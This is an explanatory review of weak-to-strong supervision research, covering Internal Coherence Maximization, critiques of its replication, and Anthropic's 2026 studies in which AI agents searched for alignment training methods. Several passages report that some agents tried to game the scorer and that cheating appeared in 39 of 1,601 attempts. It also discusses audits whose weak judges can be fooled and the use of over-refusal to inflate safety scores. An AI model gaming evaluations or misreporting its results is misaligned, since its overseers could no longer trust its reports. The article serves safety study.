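Suppose a model has to judge four sums: 17 + 25 = 42, 17 + 25 = 32, 38 + 14 = 52 and 38 + 14 = 42. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 10.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
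|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −4.2 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −6.1 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −14.3 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −36.7 |

The correct labels in the first row have the highest score. The all-true labels are the most predictable, but they contain two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both orders. If α were 50, the all-true labels would have the highest score.

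The labels in the third row are wrong about every sum, but they follow a rule, because 32 and 42 are the answers someone gets by forgetting to carry the ten. Their score depends on how readily the model recognises that mistake, so a familiar error can score higher than the correct labels.

### The search, step by step

A set of 2,560 true-or-false questions has far too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM builds up a good one gradually:

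1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It may be new or already labelled, but the search favours new ones related to those it has labelled, such as a second solution to the same problem.
3. Give the example the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
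5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

If the search happened to label 17 + 25 = 32 true at the start, that mistake could later block the right answer, 17 + 25 = 42, even if the model labels it true as well. In step 4, the search compares the consistent ways to label both equations and can correct the old label. Wen and colleagues added this step because maximising the score alone still left many contradictions.

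Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, a standard technique, and helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted in the first round and about a 17% chance after 2,560 rounds.

The number of random labels the search starts with also matters. With none, the model did little better than chance, and with random labels on every example, the search often got stuck. Starting with about eight labels, all of them wrong, lowered accuracy only moderately.

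### Results against correct labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues ran the main tests on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and Alpaca of pairs of assistant replies to compare for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy in percent.

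| Task | Untrained model | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 48 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | About 65 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM scored within about a point of correct labels wherever those existed. On Alpaca it beat crowd workers' labels by 2.5 points, but that lead is not conclusive because, with 933 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of around 1.5 points. The result is still notable because preference data had been the hardest case in 2023.

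The researchers chose the gender task because models are much better at it than people. Five human annotators averaged 60% on the test questions, and their labels for the training examples were right only 53.8% of the time.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues complicates the 2023 finding that random errors do less harm than patterned ones. The model did better with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the harm errors do depends on the model as well as on the pattern of the errors.

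### A reward model without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on data that Anthropic had used to train a released model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons between replies. The researchers trained an initial reward model on these comparisons, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

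They then used each reward model to train an assistant. The reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the unsupervised assistant's replies higher than the human-supervised assistant's in 60% of comparisons, though this doesn't directly measure what people would prefer. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

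In a later revision of the paper, the researchers moved to Claude 4 Sonnet and got less favourable results. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM labels slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Most reward models scored close to chance on two difficult chat and mathematics parts of RewardBench, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. The assistant trained with ICM roughly matched its human-supervised counterpart on average but was worse at mathematics and code.

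This is awkward for a method meant to replace human supervision as models become stronger. Wen and colleagues respond that ICM can only draw out what a model has already learned, and they still expect it to outperform human supervision once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks. That prediction is plausible but untested. For now, ICM's clearest advantage is when human labels are scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

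### How the question changes without a supervisor

Wen and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, in which the strong model ignores its weak supervisor. But the supervisor's labels in the 2023 experiments showed the strong model which task people had in mind, and also passed on the supervisor's mistakes. ICM removes both, so the information about the task has to come from the prompt, the choice of examples and the rules about contradictions.

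The original question was whether a student model can overcome its supervisor's errors. With Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the question is whether the concept that is most coherent according to the model is the one people meant. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can't be used to answer this, because it is measured from a weak supervisor's performance and ICM has no weak supervisor. On TruthfulQA, ICM closed about 97% of the gap between the untrained model and correct labels, but this isn't comparable with a PGR of 0.97 because the baselines differ.

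Human errors can still enter through pretraining even when the student has no supervisor to imitate. A popular misconception may be just as coherent as the truth to a model trained on a large amount of human writing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of where the missing supervision comes from. It defines coherence as the joint probability of all the model's answers. If a model gives its first answer a probability of 0.8, and its second a probability of 0.9 after seeing the first, the pair has a probability of 0.72. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only from earlier ones. In this account, the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which represents the best available guess about which sets of answers go together.

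Their main theorem concerns methods that penalise sets of answers according to how improbable they are under a chosen starting model. The guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when that model is the closest available match to the process that produces the true answers. Coherence should therefore help where pretraining taught the model the subject well, and mislead where it didn't. However, the theorem assumes some correct labels. When there are none, as in ICM, the theory relies on a conjecture.

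### Simpler methods and trouble reproducing the results

Wen and colleagues demonstrated a built-in limit of the method with a task designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary for Anthropic's blog, they say people must still describe the task or write the principles, because the algorithm gives limited control over what the model learns.

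Long inputs were a second limit on the original version, which had to fit many examples into one prompt. The revised paper works around this by splitting the data into parts, fine-tuning on all but one part and relabelling the part left out.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produced its results. Their project was part of MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, two training programmes for safety researchers. Prompts containing a few randomly labelled examples were enough to recover 53–93% of the gap between the untrained model and prompts with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of correctly labelled ones. The prompts seem to have helped mostly by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

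The researchers then had the model label examples and put those labels into the next prompt. They repeated this process, removing contradictions each time. This recovered 83–100% of the gap, or 91–99% with fine-tuning. Matching correct labels on these benchmarks is therefore less impressive than it first appears.

The result also depended on the small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly brought no improvement and sometimes dropped accuracy to near chance. The model presumably learned something new from correct labels at that scale. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets.

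They had trouble running ICM. Using Wen and colleagues' code and settings, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75%, then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Without correct labels to measure accuracy, a user would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them of similar problems. One of the ICM paper's own authors had independently reproduced its findings with separate code, so the problem may be in the released code, but a method this sensitive needs more outside replications.

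The computation required was another obstacle. Wen and colleagues report two to four iterations per label, but each iteration requires the model to process every example labelled so far. Total computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of examples.

Shrivastava and colleagues found two reasons to discount particular results. For TruthfulQA, the code's consistency rule groups answers by whether they are correct. If the model is sure that one answer in a group is false, the rule makes it reject the others, which leaks some information about the correct answers into a test meant to be unsupervised. The leak can't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results without the rule. On the gender task, the untrained model scored about 75% in the follow-up, not 65%, perhaps partly because of a better prompt. Correct labels raised the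 score to only 78%, so most of the model's advantage over people was available without any special method.

### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

The benchmarks were also unusually tidy, with roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, a definite answer to every question, and no distracting pattern that was easier for the model to detect than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. Because ICM took so much compute, they tested repeated relabelling instead, along with several kinds of linear probe.

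One distracting pattern came from a character in the prompt who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. It lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy less, and a change of tense hardly affected it. Almost every method sorted statements by politicians and other public figures according to political leaning, even with a prompt about whether they were true.

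Unbalanced data hurt performance on a more practical task, telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from those examples ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Correct labels may sometimes help even when they come from a different task. A probe trained on correct labels for comparing the size of numbers, a much easier task, scored 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67% with the small one.

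To test the methods on questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the version for Anthropic's blog, reports that repeated relabelling eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a more serious form of the forgotten-carry problem, in which the labels are consistent with one another but track the wrong thing.

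Combining several probes, or adding correct labels for easy examples, helped in some cases but not reliably. The study did not cover ICM, fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods from 2023, and its mixture of sums and politics was artificial. But the risk of silent failure applies more widely, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels. A developer might not discover that one had failed until it caused serious harm.

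### Did the research follow Leike?

There is a good case that Anthropic took up the problem from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Leike's programme at Anthropic closely matched his old one at OpenAI, Burns followed him there, and both worked on the 2025 paper. No post title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog from before May 2024 mentions weak-to-strong generalization.

Anthropic already had reasons to study the wider problem. In November 2022 it published experiments in which people used AI systems to help them oversee other AI systems. A month later it introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles and relies less on large-scale human feedback. Leike inherited researchers who were already working on oversight, and in *The Checklist* (2024) Sam Bowman describes leading another technical safety group at the company with a broad, long-term mandate. A method that saves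 on expensive expert labels would also be commercially useful.

Some of the ideas in the 2025 paper came from outside the Superalignment team. In 2022, before the team existed, Burns had published an unsupervised method for finding which statements a model represents as true. Peter Hase, a co-author, had studied how well training on easy examples carries over to hard ones.

Anthropic would probably have worked on supervising stronger models without Leike, but he seems the most likely reason that weak-to-strong generalization became a named part of its programme. None of the 2023 authors co-wrote the follow-up studies of early 2026, which Fabien Roger of Anthropic worked on with younger researchers. By then the original team was no longer needed to do the research, although the work may still have depended on Leike's support inside the company.

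## Automated research on weak-to-strong supervision in 2026

In April 2026 Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, returned to weak-to-strong supervision in a study where AI agents did most of the research. With Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and Joe Benton, they asked nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. On the main test the agents did far better than two human researchers. But their best method recovered much less of the performance gap on code, and another of their methods brought no measurable gain on one of Anthropic's production models.

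The Superalignment team had wanted to use methods such as weak-to-strong training to align an automated alignment researcher (AAR), but in 2026 AARs were being used to look for those methods. Anthropic hopes that a good enough method could be used to train later agents to judge research that has no numerical score. People can check the methods themselves for now, but the plan would be circular if they had to take the agents' results on trust. Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to propose them. They expect that agents optimising only for a score will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

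### The agents and the human baseline

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. Both are small enough that one round of fine-tuning takes less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions and the rest came from two other collections, so a method could not succeed just by fitting one source.

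Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published approaches:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about;
- eliciting the strong model's knowledge without a supervisor;
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Together they worked for 800 hours, or about 89 hours each, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

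Each agent had an isolated workspace without correct labels. It could train models, read the other agents' findings on a shared forum, copy their code and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, mostly having the student train on its own predictions, and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

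The agents and the two human researchers did not work under equal conditions. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a total of 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the old ones. The result is good evidence that the agents can search a well-defined problem cheaply, but weaker evidence that they are better researchers than the two people they outscored.

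### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues set out five of the discovered methods in detail. The scores are for the chat task.

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolution strategy | Reward the student for giving the same answer when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
| Posterior label model | Estimate when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and correct its labels | 0.78 |
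| Overlap density | Keep the half of the weak labels that best fit the strong model's own grouping of the examples | 0.75 |
| Two-phase curriculum | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them more gently | 0.68 |
| Learnability smoothing | Soften the labels that the strong model finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

None of them scored 0.97, so the record result has no equally full explanation.

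The two-phase curriculum differs from one of the human baselines mainly in adding a second training phase on the full data at half the learning rate, yet it scored about three times as high as the best baseline. Either the second phase matters a great deal or part of the difference came from more extensive tuning, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two.

Overlap density favours labels that agree with those of neighbouring examples. As in Lang and colleagues' neighbourhood theory, it should therefore work better when mistakes are scattered than when they are clustered.

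### Rewarding consistent answers

The 0.93 method starts from contrast-consistent search, Burns's unsupervised technique from 2022. It trains 16 versions of the student from different random starting points and combines them. Each version goes through these steps:

1. Show the strong model every pair of replies in both orders and record its internal activations. At each layer, train a probe to give confident answers that stay the same when the replies swap places. Keep the layer where this works best. No labels are necessary.
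2. The probe has found a direction that separates the replies, but nothing so far shows which end means "better". Choose the end that agrees with the weak supervisor on most examples.
3. Compare the probe with the supervisor on each example. If they agree, give the example a weight equal to the higher of their two confidence levels. If they disagree, give it a small fraction of the lower one. Then redraw the training set so that examples with higher weights appear more often.
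4. Fine-tune the strong model once through this new training set, using the supervisor's probabilities as labels.
5. Refine the student without labels. Make a small random change to its adjustable weights, try the opposite change as well, and score both on 200 training examples. Move the weights towards the change that scored higher, and repeat.

At test time, each version averages its answers over both orders. The final answer is the average of the 16 versions' predictions, excluding the most extreme at each end.

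In step 3, suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the supervisor's is 0.6, and the small fraction is a tenth. The example gets a weight of 0.9 if they agree and 0.06 if they don't, so the student would train on it 15 times as often if they agree.

The score in step 5 depends on two probabilities. Let p₁ be the student's probability that the first reply is better when reply A comes first, and p₂ the same probability when reply B comes first. The score for one example is

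(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) · |2p₁ − 1|

The first part measures consistency and the second part measures confidence. In these invented cases, reply A is the better one.

| Student's behaviour | p₁ | p₂ | Consistency | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently prefers A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Cannot decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
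| Confidently prefers B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The refinement therefore removes uncertainty and any bias towards the first reply, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A student that always picked the longer reply would score very well. Only the weak labels, in steps 2 to 4, train the student to favour quality over length. Anthropic's earlier work on unsupervised elicitation has the same weakness, but here the weak supervisor partly corrects it, unless the supervisor also favours longer replies.

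### Estimating the supervisor's mistakes

The posterior label model, which scored 0.78, keeps the weak labels but treats each one as evidence from a witness who is sometimes wrong.

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which reply is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders. Turn its average preference into a probability that A is better.
2. For each example, record how confident the supervisor is, how strongly the model leans, how much that leaning varies between prompts, and whether the two agree.
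3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the supervisor's error rate from these four features. The fit uses only the weak labels and the strong model's opinions.
4. Combine the strong model's probability with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
5. Fine-tune the strong model on the corrected labels. Then use the student's improved predictions to re-estimate the error rates, correct the labels again and repeat once more.

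Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.8, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on examples like this, the corrected probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The label now favours A, against the supervisor. The result changes with the numbers:

| Strong model's probability for A | Supervisor's accuracy on such examples | Corrected probability for A |
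|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 70% | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 95% | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.52 | 70% | 0.32 |

If the supervisor is equally accurate whichever reply is better, the method overrules the supervisor only when the strong model's confidence is greater than the supervisor's accuracy. In the last row, the strong model favors A only slightly, so the method keeps the supervisor's label.

Step 3 is the difficult part because there are no correct labels to measure the supervisor's error rate against, so the method has to estimate it largely from the supervisor's disagreements with the strong model. If the strong model is confidently wrong about some type of reply, the method will treat the supervisor's correct labels as errors and replace them with wrong ones.

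Both methods depend heavily on what the strong model would predict without supervision. The 2023 experiments mostly tested how a student generalizes from flawed labels. Wen and colleagues allowed any method of eliciting the strong model's ability, including methods that didn't rely on generalization. A PGR of 0.97 therefore shows that the agents found a way to get good answers from the student, but not that the student had learned to recognize its supervisor's errors.

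### How much of the gain is real

The agents could request scores as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates the result. If an agent submits 100 equally good versions, each with a true PGR of 0.80, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.05, the best will probably score around 0.93. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes the last few hundredths of the record meaningless.

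Some agents also tried to game the scorer, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they detected.

The methods are better tested on tasks that played no part in the search. The researchers transferred two of them to mathematics and code, where the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods.

| Task | Best agent method | Another leading method |
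|---|---|---|
| Chat, used for the search | 0.97 | Not stated |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Code | 0.47 | Below 0 |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for that task, so some of its benefit clearly carried over. The other method left the student worse than its supervisor on code. According to Wen and colleagues, this method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse on code than on mathematics.

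The result is credible but smaller than the headline claim. The agents found at least one method that beats the older ones on three tasks, all with yes-or-no answers and all tested on the same pair of small models. The results are also reported as PGR rather than accuracy, so readers can't easily tell how many more questions the student gets right.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried an agent-found method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Their best configuration improved held-out accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

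The two published accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary. Wen and colleagues identify it in the technical post as the posterior label model, which was one of the top performers but well behind the best method. The technical post is the better source because it names the method and explains what went wrong.

The explanation fits the arithmetic above. The untrained model had only slight preferences between the replies, as in the last row of the table of corrected labels, so the method had little basis for overruling the weak labels. The researchers suspect they asked the model too crudely. They made it choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first.

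The posterior label model also resembles the method that failed on code, because both rely on the strong model's untrained predictions. Neither account says they are the same method. If they are, the production test used the one that failed on code, and the method that reached 0.97 has not been tested at production scale.

One configuration of one method failed to improve one model, which is too little evidence to conclude that none of the agents' ideas would work. The failure is therefore less damning than it sounded in some coverage, such as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which reported that the results "vanished in production". But Anthropic had every reason to want a positive result, and it says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the methods to transfer.

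### From weak supervision to known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used similar agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and contrasted them with scalable oversight, where progress is hard to judge.

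Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking).

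This measure resembles PGR, but its scale runs from the untrained student's score to a perfect score. Most of the study also reverses the weak-to-strong setup, because a frontier model was improving models of two to seven billion parameters.

Even so, three of the side experiments are relevant to the April result. They appear in the appendices of the later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

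One study tested what happens when agents optimise for a single benchmark, as the April agents had done with chat. On resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two related benchmarks. This shows that a method optimised for one benchmark can fail on related ones, although the April method transferred much better, at least to mathematics.

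Another compared benchmark scores with behaviour in open-ended audits, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke the failure and an AI judge rates the outcome from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. On deception, the untrained model averaged 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The audit detected no improvement from the mid-ranked method to the top-ranked one. Only four methods were tested on each of two failures, so this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if agents spend the later part of a search fitting the benchmark.

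The last experiment tested starting directions, which had helped a great deal in April. In August, giving each of five agents a different human idea to start from made the search more varied for only about 20 methods, and the final results were no better. The agents may have needed less help because they used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature. If so, human guidance on this kind of task became less useful within a few months.

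The August study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted any. Chen and colleagues point out that the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%. But the human figure is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of those.

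### A weaker model trains its successor

The part of the follow-up closest to the original problem reversed the roles, with Claude Sonnet 5 designing alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The early version had received some supervised training on alignment data but lacked most of the training Anthropic gives its products.

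Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions against an audit that covered ten failures at once. The best solution used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Chen and colleagues report that it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. On that measure, Sonnet 5 achieved about 90% as much as Anthropic's full training.

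The score needs some unpacking. According to the retitled paper, it is the share of the ten failures that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the improvements among those:

score = (number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed

A score of 65% could mean that all ten failures improved by 65%, or that eight improved by about 81% and two didn't improve at all. The two models could therefore have similar totals but quite different weaknesses.

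The paper is inconsistent about which failures the audit covers. According to the main text, Sonnet 5 addressed the same ten failures as the rest of the study, but the appendix it refers to lists a largely different set. That list includes self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, and omits power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection. If the Opus 4.8 experiment used the appendix's list, its result provides little evidence about several of the failures that would matter most in a superhuman model.

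The researchers rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests, notice more often that it was being tested, or get significantly worse on one of the ten failures. Without these checks, the easiest way to raise a safety score is to make the model less useful. In a similar week-long run on the open model GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable version scored 21.6%, while a version that scored 48.0% was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests.

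The comparison with the released model still favours Sonnet 5, because its 65% is the best score on the same audit that guided its search, whereas Anthropic's production training has to deal with many problems the audit doesn't measure. The efficiency comparison has the same problem, since a dataset aimed at ten failures should be smaller than one that trains the whole character of an assistant. Anthropic's summary says that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure, which would imply a procedure with 30 million examples or more. The paper makes a more modest comparison, with published recipes for open models that use about 300,000 to 1.4 million examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

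### Designing training and supplying labels

Sonnet 5 improved a stronger model mostly by doing engineering work, whereas the weak supervisor in the 2023 research provided the labels used to train the stronger model. The Sonnet 5 experiment is therefore not a straightforward example of weak-to-strong generalization at production scale.

If Sonnet 5 designs a poor dataset, the trained model gets a bad audit score and Sonnet 5 tries something else. It can do this without having to determine whether any particular answer by the stronger model is right. If it taught the stronger model directly, its mistakes would go straight into the training.

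Designing training can work even when the designer is weaker than the model being trained, but it depends on an audit that can recognise good behaviour, so it doesn't solve the original problem. In Chen and colleagues' audits of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, which is reasonable for models of a few billion parameters. If the model under test became much more capable than its judge, the choice of dataset would again rely on weak supervision, because the judge would start to miss subtle failures and the designer would select datasets that produced them.

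The problem would return in a milder form, though. A weak supervisor passes on thousands of judgements, one for each example, while an audit influences the final model through only about 50 overall scores, so its errors have fewer ways to affect the model. A much longer search would weaken this protection, since more attempts mean more chances to find a model that scores well because the judge is mistaken.

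A direct test would keep Sonnet 5's method and make the judge progressively weaker, while a stronger judge privately recorded the true results. If the two judges' scores diverged as the search went on, researchers could measure how much safety was lost. The test would also need a wider gap between designer and student, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are nearly equal, only two points apart on a capability index.

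### A narrower title

Chen and colleagues later changed the title of their paper. In the original title, they claimed that automated researchers could "reliably mitigate alignment failures". In the new one, they dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They give no reason for the change.

The abstract changed in the same direction. It originally said that the agents improved safety while preserving general capability, and now says "largely preserving". It also now calls the human researchers' methods "one-shot", which makes it clearer that the researchers had no chance to revise them. The main results stayed the same.

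The new wording fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues report that the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer would notice a ten-point loss in a product, but these losses passed the study's own check because, with 200 test prompts, it can reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

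"Well-characterized" is the more important qualification. The method needs a benchmark to optimise against, so it can't address failures that nobody has described yet or that are too rare to measure. Chen and colleagues also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automating research is more dangerous on tasks that people are bad at judging, because errors go unnoticed. Weak-to-strong supervision of a superhuman model would be such a task.

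A review of all the agents' work found signs of cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method.

### Reactions and missing replications

Press coverage of the August study mostly repeated Anthropic's figures, with a few useful reservations. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* cautions that the scores of 65% and 72% don't show that the agents reproduced the whole safety process behind a commercial model. Some coverage also misdescribed the figures. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* describes the April result as a success rate of 97%, against 23% for people. These figures are PGR scores, not accuracy, so the student may have answered far fewer than 97% of the questions correctly.

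Clubic also reports broader doubts about automated research. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University co-wrote a study, published ten days before Anthropic's, in which agents failed to carry out open-ended research on their own. The agents gave up promising lines of work too early and ignored outside feedback. The study assessed only two papers written by agents, and Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that its design was partly subjective. Najoung Kim of Boston University is also cautious about automated research.

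These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. The agents in April and August received a score after every attempt, so they could quickly see when to abandon an idea. Agents doing open-ended research have to judge that for themselves. Anthropic makes much the same distinction, saying that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are far messier.

By December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either study. Both teams released their code, so the obstacle is probably cost or lack of interest. Repeating the whole April search would cost about $18,000, but testing the methods it found would cost much less. The two-phase curriculum needs only one student, and a fine-tuning run on models of this size takes less than two hours. An outside group could test the curriculum and the 16-model consistency method on new tasks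 and other pairs of models, fixing the settings in advance and using the test set only once.
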